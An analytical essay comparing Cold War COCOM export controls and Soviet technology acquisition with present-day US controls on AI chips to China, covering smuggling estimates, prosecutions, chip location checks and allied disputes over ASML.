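Border checks stopped some deals in those years. Weiss writes that the Commerce Department once discovered that the KGB was buying an embargoed computer through a company created solely for that purchase. Officials intercepted the container and replaced the computer with sandbags. Such a company offers few leads to other deals, whereas Vetrov's papers named more than 200 officers at ten KGB stations and gave more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

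According to Weiss, the papers also showed that the collectors obtained two thirds to three quarters of what Moscow had asked for. The Pentagon's figure of about a third a year is compatible with this because unmet requests stayed open and could be met in later years.

Even this evidence did not settle how much harm the programme had done. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) quotes a former White House intelligence official who recalled that the FBI thought others were overstating the losses.

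### Sabotage and the pipeline story

The best-documented Western response to Farewell was to expel Soviet officers. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Weiss writes that NATO countries expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and that KGB technology collection in Europe collapsed. But the Stasi, whose sources also served Moscow, kept collecting technology until 1989.

Weiss also describes a secret sabotage programme, which he had proposed to CIA director William Casey in January 1982. Since the CIA now had the KGB's shopping list, it could supply altered versions of the items on it. Weiss says that doctored chips reached Soviet military equipment, that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that a gas pipeline received "flawed turbines". He thought the scheme would work even if the KGB found out, because Moscow would then distrust everything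 its collectors had obtained. Weiss is describing his own idea, and he cites no Soviet records of the damage.

Thomas Reed, who had also worked for Reagan's National Security Council, wrote in 2004 that sabotaged control software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson 2024) also lists pipeline control software among the altered goods, but Weiss mentions neither software nor an explosion. The timing also casts doubt on the story. By Oleson's account, the first altered goods were shipped only some months into 1982, which left little time for the Soviets to install the software and for it to fail. A former KGB chief in the region remembered a smaller explosion that spring and blamed poor construction. The expulsions are well established and the sabotage programme is plausible, but the explosion Reed described remains unproven.

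### A computer at the docks and machines in a shipyard

The best-known border seizure of the period came in November 1983. Richard Müller, a West German trader, had arranged for a South African company to buy an American VAX 11/782 computer, which he planned to send on to the Soviet Union. At the request of US Customs, West German officers removed containers from a Swedish freighter in Hamburg, and Swedish customs seized more when the ship reached Sweden. The officers had known which ship to search. Without a tip, they would have had to find a few containers among the thousands that passed through the port.

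Toshiba Machine's sale of milling machines did more lasting political damage. In 1981 the Japanese company agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines that could cut a propeller while moving along nine axes at once. Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. COCOM banned such sales, so the exporters described simpler machines in their paperwork. The first machines left Japan at the end of 1982 and went to a Leningrad shipyard, where they could make quieter submarine propellers.

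The machines passed through customs without trouble. In December 1985 a man named Kumagai, who had worked on the deal for a Japanese trading company, wrote to COCOM about it. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Only in 1987, after Washington pressed the matter, did Japanese police raid the company, more than four years after the first delivery. (The scandal also caused a bitter quarrel between the United States and two allies.)

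The US Navy had noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter, which gave Washington a reason to take Kumagai's letter seriously. But the navy could not have inferred the sale from this alone. Some of the quieter submarines had entered service before the machines arrived, and another possible explanation was that John Walker, an American sailor, had told the Soviets how easily the United States could hear their submarines. The military trucks in Afghanistan were easier to trace, because American officials already knew which factory had bought Western equipment.

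### Dividing seizures by a detection rate

These discoveries suggest that seizures are a poor guide to the total. Border officers caught part of one computer system, while Vetrov revealed a programme that had run for a decade. Analysts who have only a seizure count can estimate the total by dividing it by the share of smuggled goods that they think officers catch. The figures for an invented haul of 1,000 chips show how much depends on that guess:

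| Assumed share caught | Total smuggled or attempted | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The seizure count itself gives no hint which row is right.

Detecting a shipment is also easier than seizing it, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often trace earlier deals. In Operation Gatekeeper, a recent American case, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that the government seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, less than a third of the value of those chips.

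### Estimates of smuggled AI chips

Three groups have published estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing. It converts all three into H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its processing power relative to Nvidia's H100. The ranges in brackets are meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure:

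| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

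Epoch AI combined two calculations. One starts with indictments and news reports, which allege that smugglers diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divided by an assumed detection rate of about 25 per cent. If half of the alleged chips reached China, for example, the total would be 141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method was about 530,000. If the detection rate in the example were 10 per cent, the total would be 1.4 million, and if it were 80 per cent, the total would be 176,000.

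No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, which it put at 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, which it put at 33 per cent. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the list of allegations.

The other calculation starts from the number of dealers inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Reporters for American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 7,800 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them shows that a count of dealers is of little use without good sales figures. After adding an allowance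 for chips that bypass dealers, Epoch AI's median estimate was about 700,000 chips through 2025.

Epoch AI then averaged the two results, which makes the final estimate look more certain than it is. Its lower limit is about 290,000, higher than the lower limits of the two calculations (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging narrows the range because errors in one calculation may cancel errors in the other, but they will not cancel if both are wrong in the same direction.

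A better check would count the chips that appear in both records, as in the example of the defector's list. Epoch AI could not do this because it did not know, for instance, how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 had come from the alleged Super Micro scheme.

The estimates are good evidence that smuggling is large, and Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. They are much weaker evidence about whether enforcement is improving, because the number of known cases can change with the detection rate as well as with the amount of smuggling.

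### What prosecutors have found

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. The scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports.

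The $2.5 billion is the value of servers that a front company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China, in April and May 2025, though it also says that most of the servers went there. Sun's plea makes this part of Epoch AI's list more credible than it was when the group published its estimate in April.

Other cases were similar. The Department of Justice accuses three people of using the names of Thai companies to buy servers meant for China. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company in connection with $300 million worth of servers that had allegedly gone through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes how the smugglers in Operation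 Gatekeeper also falsified export papers and relabelled Nvidia chips.

Inspections have not always helped. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Liaw and an alleged conspirator used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from real servers, then put the labels on fake server boxes. An inspector who checked only the labels would have wrongly concluded that the real servers were there.

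Megaspeed came under suspicion because it had imported more Nvidia processors than Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. A news investigation cited by Epoch AI found that the company had imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, or some could have been in storage. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of smuggling into China. He said he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June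 2025.

Huang said that servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installed them, and that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to open every box. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and he blamed diversion on "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Excluding Megaspeed would reduce Epoch AI's total for alleged diversions from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

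### AI servers compared with Cold War cargo

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. The 256 servers needed to train DeepSeek's V3 would weigh about 33 tonnes, which a few shipping containers could carry, and would draw less than 3 megawatts, too little to stand out among China's data centres. A smuggler can also divide the load into many small shipments, and each server works by itself. If Müller split up a VAX, the Soviets needed all the essential parts to arrive before they could use it.

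Many people knew about the sale of the propeller machines because engineers from the makers had to travel to Leningrad to install them. Smuggled AI chips are easier to hide in this respect, because Chinese engineers already run large numbers of legally bought Nvidia servers and can install smuggled ones without foreign help. The results are also less visible, since a model trained on smuggled chips looks no different from one trained on legal chips.

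Other features help investigators. AI servers carry serial numbers, so chip designers could compare sales with what customers have installed. Orders large enough to be useful also create invoices, bank transfers and potential witnesses.

### Checking where a chip is

Unlike a 1980s milling machine, a chip can also help to prove its own location. In the simplest method, a trusted computer sends the chip a message over the internet, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 100*t* kilometres of the computer.

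If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. The method can't find a chip that is still in its box, so a company would have to explain any chip that didn't reply. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could rent it remotely.

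The Chip Security Act would accept inspections, company declarations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements.

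A version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies could move incriminating goods before a scheduled visit. The fake boxes in the Super Micro case suggest the danger is real. Unannounced visits would help, provided inspectors opened the boxes and tested the servers.

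According to Faisal, Tim Scott's approval was the last one congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the defence bill. But they had not released the final text by 4 December 2026.

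## Whether the embargo or the Soviet economy caused the lag

The Soviet Union stayed years behind the West in computing despite the embargoed equipment it obtained. That lag alone does not measure the embargo's effect, because central planning might have held Soviet computing back even with free trade. Lind and Mastanduno concede that the effect of controls is difficult to separate from other causes. A clean test would need a planned economy that could buy whatever technology it wanted, or a market economy under the same embargo. Researchers have had neither, so they have relied on a factory, an industry or a period that the embargo affected only slightly.

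Much of the argument concerns absorption, a country's ability to put acquired technology into reliable production and wide use. In *Longer Leadtimes*, the CIA distinguished between assimilation, when one user masters a technology, and diffusion, when its use spreads through the economy. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a study for the research institute RAND, added the harder test of whether the country can build on its imports to make advances of its own. Gustafson also cites experts who thought that absorbing each rouble of imported equipment required about five roubles of supporting investment, for instance in training.

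### Faults in the planned economy

The CIA's 1985 assessment of Soviet computing listed nine reasons for the lag, and export controls were not among them. Planners could not adjust quickly when a design changed, so factories often ran short of components. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Managers put output quotas ahead of quality and had little incentive to take risks with new technology. Design institutes worked so separately from factories that some products needed redesigning before production. Ministries feuded, and customers got late repairs and poor help with installation. Officials also restricted access to computers, partly because they feared that opponents of the regime would use them.

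The remaining reason, a lag in computer-aided design and manufacturing, is partly circular, since a lack of good computers helped cause it. The embargo could have contributed to this lag and to the lag in test equipment that the CIA also mentioned, so the list does not prove that controls had no effect.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979) how Soviet incentives could discourage factory managers from installing better equipment. Suppose a factory has a quota of 1,000 machines a year and normally makes 1,050, which earns its manager a bonus. Installing better equipment stops production for two months, so output falls to 875 and the manager loses the bonus. The next year the factory makes 1,300 and the bonus returns, but planners then raise the quota to 1,300, which makes the manager's job harder than before.

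These faults also slowed the use of Soviet inventions, which an embargo could not have kept out of Soviet factories. The CIA cited a 1979 comparison of how quickly three countries put a sample of their inventions to work. After two years, the United States and West Germany were using about two thirds of theirs, while the Soviet Union was using 23 per cent.

### The Yerevan memory plant

A factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, comes close to showing what these faults did when the embargo did not block a purchase. The Soviet Union bought the whole factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in wires coated with a thin magnetic film. This memory was very expensive, at about a dollar a bit, but it kept its data without power and withstood radiation. American engineers used it in the guidance computers of the Polaris and Poseidon missiles. The company also supplied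 enough documentation for the Soviets to build more such plants.

The company handed over the factory in December 1976. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year, more than equivalent plants in Japan, or 180 million in 18 months. According to the CIA's 1985 assessment, it made fewer than eight million in that time, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet base metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

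The embargo can't easily explain this shortfall, since the Soviets had both the machines and the instructions. Part of it may have been an ordinary slow start. The National Academies panel noted that American companies need a lot of care and time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories, even with full access to the equipment and the process. But the bad metal was a separate problem. A modern factory depends on many suppliers, and the Soviets had not imported those along with the factory.

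Even at full output, the plant would not have brought the Soviet Union level with Japan, because the Japanese company that supplied it stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it delivered the plant.

### Industries that could buy from the West

One factory may have been unlucky, so a whole industry is better evidence. Western companies sold chemical plants to the Soviet Union legally and in large numbers, and between 1959 and 1963 the Soviets bought at least 50 complete ones. Malcolm Hill and Philip Hanson surveyed 31 chemical projects, and the CIA used their results to compare how many years Soviet and Western buyers took to get imported plant running:

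| Stage | Soviet Union | West |
|---|---|---|
| First inquiry to end of negotiations | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| End of negotiations to first production | 5.2 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 3.1 to 3.8 |

Soviet buyers took about twice as long. They paid very little interest on capital, so idle equipment cost them almost nothing, and officials limited contact between plant managers and foreign suppliers. Some managers were reluctant to use their own judgement. Lind and Mastanduno repeat Hanson's example of British exporters who had to expand an instruction to open a valve, telling the operator to use both hands and turn it anticlockwise three times. The delays had not shortened over 20 years in which Soviet buyers dealt with the same Western firms.

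*The Technological Level of Soviet Industry* (1977), which Amann, Cooper and Davies edited at the University of Birmingham, allows a wider comparison. It covered armaments, nuclear technology, electric power, metallurgy, machine tools, computers and chemicals. In most of these industries, according to the summary in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, the gap with the West had not narrowed substantially in 15 to 20 years. Yet the industries faced very different controls. COCOM tried to keep all weapons technology from the Soviets, while Western companies could sell them whole chemical plants. (No industry was an entirely clean case, since COCOM's lists also covered some power-generating and metalworking equipment.)

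Freedom to buy was therefore not enough to close the gap, but the embargo may still have affected computers. The Birmingham finding is about whether gaps narrowed, and a gap that held steady could still have been wider in computing than in other industries. Soviet industry did best in fields such as metallurgy and power transmission, where engineers could make progress by building larger versions of familiar equipment. Computer technology changed faster, which left them less time to catch up.

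Western governments embargoed the technologies the Soviet military most wanted, and Soviet leaders gave those same technologies the most money and the best engineers. This extra effort may have hidden some of the embargo's damage, which further complicates the comparison.

Suppose the Soviet chemical industry was six years behind without an embargo and computing was eight years behind with one. The embargo's effect is the difference between computing's eight-year lag and the lag it would have had without the embargo, which may not be six years. If rapid change alone would have put computing eight years behind, the embargo added nothing, but if high priority would otherwise have cut the lag to three years, the embargo added five.

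Comparing periods instead of industries has similar problems. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and that the technology gap did not close. They think the main causes were internal, especially poor absorption of foreign technology and a stagnant research system. The National Academies panel likewise found the Soviets five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and not catching up, despite their huge effort to acquire it. But the 1969 relaxation was partial, and the Pentagon believed that the West's lead in microelectronics had roughly halved between the mid-1970s and 1985. If the Pentagon was right, which is doubtful, imported equipment did help narrow at least one important gap.

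### Evidence that the embargo mattered

Hanson writes in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that the Soviet Union, like other countries that developed late, got part of its growth from absorbing and spreading foreign technology. If so, restricting that technology would have slowed growth to some extent. This fits Hanson's earlier verdict that the embargo probably delayed Soviet military progress. The reasoning holds even if the Soviets used imports poorly, as long as they did better with them than without.

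Moscow was willing to pay at least double for forbidden equipment, which also suggests that the equipment was useful. But ministries were spending the state's money, and according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* they had no reliable way to compare what an import cost with what it was worth. The high price is therefore good evidence that the embargo raised costs, but weaker evidence that it lengthened the lag.

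The progress that followed successful acquisitions is better evidence. In its estimate, the National Intelligence Council called Western technology a major factor in recent Soviet progress and predicted that further gains on the West would depend largely on acquiring more of it, especially in microelectronics, computers and automated production. In the assessment that blamed the Soviet economy for the lag, the CIA still expected a complete foreign factory, or detailed production know-how, to narrow a particular gap "at least temporarily".

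Glitz and Meyersson's study of East German espionage addresses the question of what caused the lag most directly. All the sectors it compared were centrally planned, yet those that received more stolen information caught up more with West Germany. Better access to technology therefore helped even in a planned economy, which implies that denying access did some harm. However, the study measured the effect of information, whereas an embargo mainly restricts goods.

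Soviet military industry also absorbed imported technology better than the civilian examples suggest. The CIA found that defence and energy projects usually got imported equipment working promptly, because officials let the users join the negotiations, released foreign currency quickly and stepped in to ensure delivery. The National Intelligence Council estimated that the Soviets put computer technology into deployed military systems six years faster, on average, than the United States did, which offset part of their lag. COCOM mainly targeted the military sector, so delays at chemical plants are an imperfect guide to the embargo's effect.

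### How the two causes combined

The embargo and the economy also affected each other. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* argues that weak absorption increased the Soviet need for imports while making each import less effective. A country that doesn't learn enough from its first foreign factory to build the second one itself must go back to the supplier, who can refuse. On this view, denial is most effective where absorption is weak, because the target keeps needing foreign equipment. In the chemical industry, for example, the CIA reported that after 20 years of imports, Soviet machine builders had made only limited progress in producing the specialised equipment that the industry needed.

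If the two causes reinforced each other, there is no single correct way to divide the lag between them. Suppose an embargo alone would put an efficient country one year behind, and central planning alone would put a country with free trade four years behind, but the two together put the Soviet Union eight years behind. Lifting the embargo would then shorten the lag by four years and ending central planning would shorten it by seven, which adds up to more than the whole lag.

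A simple formula helps to show where the harm from denial comes from. The delay that a refused sale causes is

*H* − *I*

where *H* is the time the target needs to develop the technology at home and *I* is the time it needs to import it and get it working. The CIA cited a survey of 132 projects in which new technology developed by the Soviet chemical industry took 15 years. Importing took 6.7 years, so a refusal would have cost the industry about eight. This figure is too high, because the 15 years run until a plant reaches normal output and the 6.7 years only until it starts production. If reaching normal output took another three years, the delay would have been about five.

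Slow absorption of imports makes *I* longer, which reduces the delay. By the same rough calculation, a refusal would have delayed Soviet buyers by more than 11 years if they had got their imports working as fast as Western buyers did. Slow development at home makes *H* longer, which increases the delay. The Soviet economy was slow at both, largely for the same reasons. Denial did harm because the Soviet economy could not produce a substitute, and its poor use of imports reduced that harm.

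### A target that absorbs well

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not use the technology it obtained. They predict that controls will achieve less against China, partly because China can. Their account of the Soviet Union weakens the case for chip controls in one respect, because if the Soviet economy caused most of the lag, supporters cannot credit COCOM with all of it and then expect a similar lag in a country that absorbs technology well.

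But the prediction that controls will achieve less needs further argument. If Soviet factories would have wasted much of the equipment that COCOM refused them, the refusals did them little harm. An efficient country would make full use of the same equipment, so being refused it would do more harm.

Gustafson thought that in the lagging Soviet industries that bought most of the foreign technology, internal obstacles mattered far more than any embargo the West could devise. But in certain high-priority fields, notably military ones, Soviet engineers were already skilled and learned a great deal from foreign technology, and Gustafson saw "a clear case for export controls" there.

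Lind and Mastanduno could answer that skilled engineers are also better at making substitutes and at learning from goods that get past the embargo. How much this matters depends on the product. If a country could get a foreign machine working in two years but would need four to develop its own, refusing the sale would delay it by two years. If it would need twelve, the delay would be ten years, however well its factories use imports.

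## Keeping allied suppliers in line

If several countries make a machine and only one embargoes it, the buyer usually orders from another country, and the embargoing country loses business without gaining any security. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) describes this danger in the US controls of October 2022. Until the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar rules, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could take over the sales that American toolmakers had to give up.

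### Why each ally is tempted to sell

Suppose two allied countries, A and B, both make a machine that an adversary wants. The order is worth 6 to a single seller, or 3 each if both countries sell. If the adversary gets the machine from either of them, each ally must spend 4 more on defence. The possible results are:

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
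| A sells | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B refuses, A gains 2 by selling. If B sells, A has to pay for the extra defence anyway, and selling as well reduces its loss from 4 to 1. A therefore does better by selling, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both sell and each loses 1, though neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

A penalty for selling can change this. With a penalty of 2.5, A will refuse as long as B refuses, because selling alone would leave A at −0.5. But if A finds out that B is selling, A will sell too, because selling then leaves A at −3.5 and refusing leaves it at −4. Only a penalty above 3 makes refusing better for A whether or not B sells.

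The allies also have to agree on how great the danger is. If B thinks the adversary's new machine would add only 1 to B's own defence costs, B expects to gain 5 by selling when no other ally does, so even a penalty of 4 won't stop it.

### How COCOM held together

COCOM's members had to agree unanimously on what to control, and each decision applied to all of them. A government that restricted its own companies could therefore expect their competitors in other member countries to face the same restriction. Members agreed easily at first, when, as Bown points out, Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war and depended on American aid, so the early lists largely reflected American wishes. The threat of losing that aid worked like the penalty in the example.

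The allies also shared a view of the threat. They belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war. Refusing sales cost them fairly little because trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of their total trade. Washington made separate arrangements with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland, and later with Austria, Finland and South Korea.

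Lind and Mastanduno think COCOM worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the United States generally deferred to its allies' preference for a short list of restricted goods. A short list meant each ally had fewer sales to give up.

### Exceptions and unauthorised sales

A member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or if military use seemed unlikely. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The United States wanted many of them for its own companies, which made it harder to refuse other members' requests. The Nixon administration approved one such exception for the American machines that ground bearings for Soviet missile designers. The number of exceptions doesn't show how much harm they did, because many may have covered goods of little military value.

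Some companies sold without permission. French firms supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines that COCOM banned, and the French government later argued that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that COCOM "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for similar equipment but reconsidered when it learned of the French sales. It behaved like country A when the penalty was 2.5.

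The actual penalty was far smaller. Bown reports that Japanese courts imposed a $15,000 fine, while one estimate found that developing new ways to track the quieter submarines would cost $8 billion. Investigators also found that Toshiba's Norwegian partner, Kongsberg, had been working on similar sales with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s.

In 1988 Congress authorised the US government to ban imports from foreign companies that broke COCOM's rules, and to sue them for the cost of restoring America's military position. Bown argues that these harsher penalties gave member governments a reason to block new entries to the control list, since any member could keep a product off it. COCOM's members dissolved it before anyone could tell whether governments would do this.

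### Controls as a diplomatic signal

The allies had agreed to control exports for military reasons, but Washington also used controls to reward or punish Soviet behaviour. Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened them in response to events such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Some of these restrictions covered goods that COCOM allowed, including equipment for oil and gas exploration. At other times, State Department officials wanted to relax controls to encourage arms agreements. Critics called this "light switch" diplomacy. European governments had little reason to give up sales to support controls that Washington might soon lift.

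The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. In 1982 he extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. Britain faced layoffs as a result, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The British were especially angry because the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. France's foreign minister warned that the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance.

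European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted it that November. According to a history of the crisis that Lind and Mastanduno quote, the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". The allies had never accepted this control, so the episode is weak evidence of how well they kept to the ones they had agreed to. But it shows that American pressure could fail against governments that no longer depended on American aid and thought the sale benefited them.

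### What the controls cost American industry

Where US rules were stricter than those of its allies, American companies lost business to allied competitors. The best-known estimate of these losses is in an appendix to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). The consultant William Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put the cost at $9.3 billion in 1985, along with 188,000 jobs:

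| Cost | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Paperwork | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

Almost two thirds of the total losses came from sales to friendly countries. A West German company that built an American part into its product might need Washington's permission to resell it, so a Japanese part was easier to use. The National Academies panel heard repeatedly in Europe that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Finan found that losses were heaviest on goods of low or medium military importance, where controls did the least good. He would have expected almost no loss of competitiveness if all CoCom members had applied identical rules.

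The figure for Western sales is extrapolated from a single industry. Finan had evidence that controls reduced American exports of analytic instruments to other COCOM countries by 7 to 12 per cent. He took 10 per cent as typical, applied it to other industries, and used his judgement to adjust it for different destinations and licences. He called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, and probably a low one because it left out long-term effects. But the total counts some money twice, because it adds lost profits to lost revenue, which already includes them.

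Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for export controls, suggested that the report's drafters cared more about business profits than security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel included technology executives, but its chairman, Lew Allen, had run the National Security Agency, and its members also included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA.

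Elwell (2000) makes a more serious criticism in *Export Controls*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. When a company loses an export order, its workers and factories can usually make something else, though less profitably. Elwell judged that the loss to the whole economy was between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion in lost exports, that gives a loss of between $0.4 billion and $2.6 billion. Finan instead doubled the lost exports to allow for effects on the rest of the economy, which accounts for a large part of his $17.1 billion total. Elwell's percentages came from studies of other trade policies, so they are rough too.

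Supporters of controls pointed to the much larger cost of Soviet access to Western technology. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of this technology added $20 billion to $50 billion a year to Western defence spending. The estimate covers technology the Soviets obtained despite the controls. To justify the controls, the Pentagon would have needed to show how much more the Soviets would have obtained without them.

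### The Dutch and Japanese equipment rules

With no standing body like COCOM, the United States negotiates with each government separately, and the delays have given Chinese companies time to stockpile. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July and the Netherlands until September. China imported $5 billion worth of such equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries. These figures appear in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 comparison of export control laws.

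CSIS found that the allies had enough legal power to require licences for chipmaking tools. The Dutch used a European Union provision on public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of equipment. But the allies lacked the broader US powers. None had a close equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. None had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on a list like the US Entity List. Unlike the US rules, the Dutch and Japanese rules did not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

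Without such powers, companies can avoid a control by moving production. In 2019, when Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese companies made the chemicals at subsidiaries there instead.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan came closest to the American approach. CSIS describes it as a partial exception among allies because some of its chip controls applied to China as a whole, and other rules limited how much its citizens and companies could help Chinese chipmakers.

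South Korea had used a law protecting industrial secrets to block some transfers, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it had not adopted its own chip export controls. Its companies reduced sales of advanced chips to China to comply with US rules. In return, the Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC waivers to supply their own factories in China with less advanced technology. Like COCOM's exceptions, the waivers kept the suppliers cooperating by weakening the embargo. But in December 2024 the United States extended its own rules to South Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, though South Korea could be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

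### The 2026 dispute over ASML

The main dispute in 2026 is over deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than EUV. SMIC has used them to make AI chips for Huawei. The MATCH Act, which its supporters want to attach to the annual US defence bill, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)).

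Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that a US bill to curb ASML's sales could end the company's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, while Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

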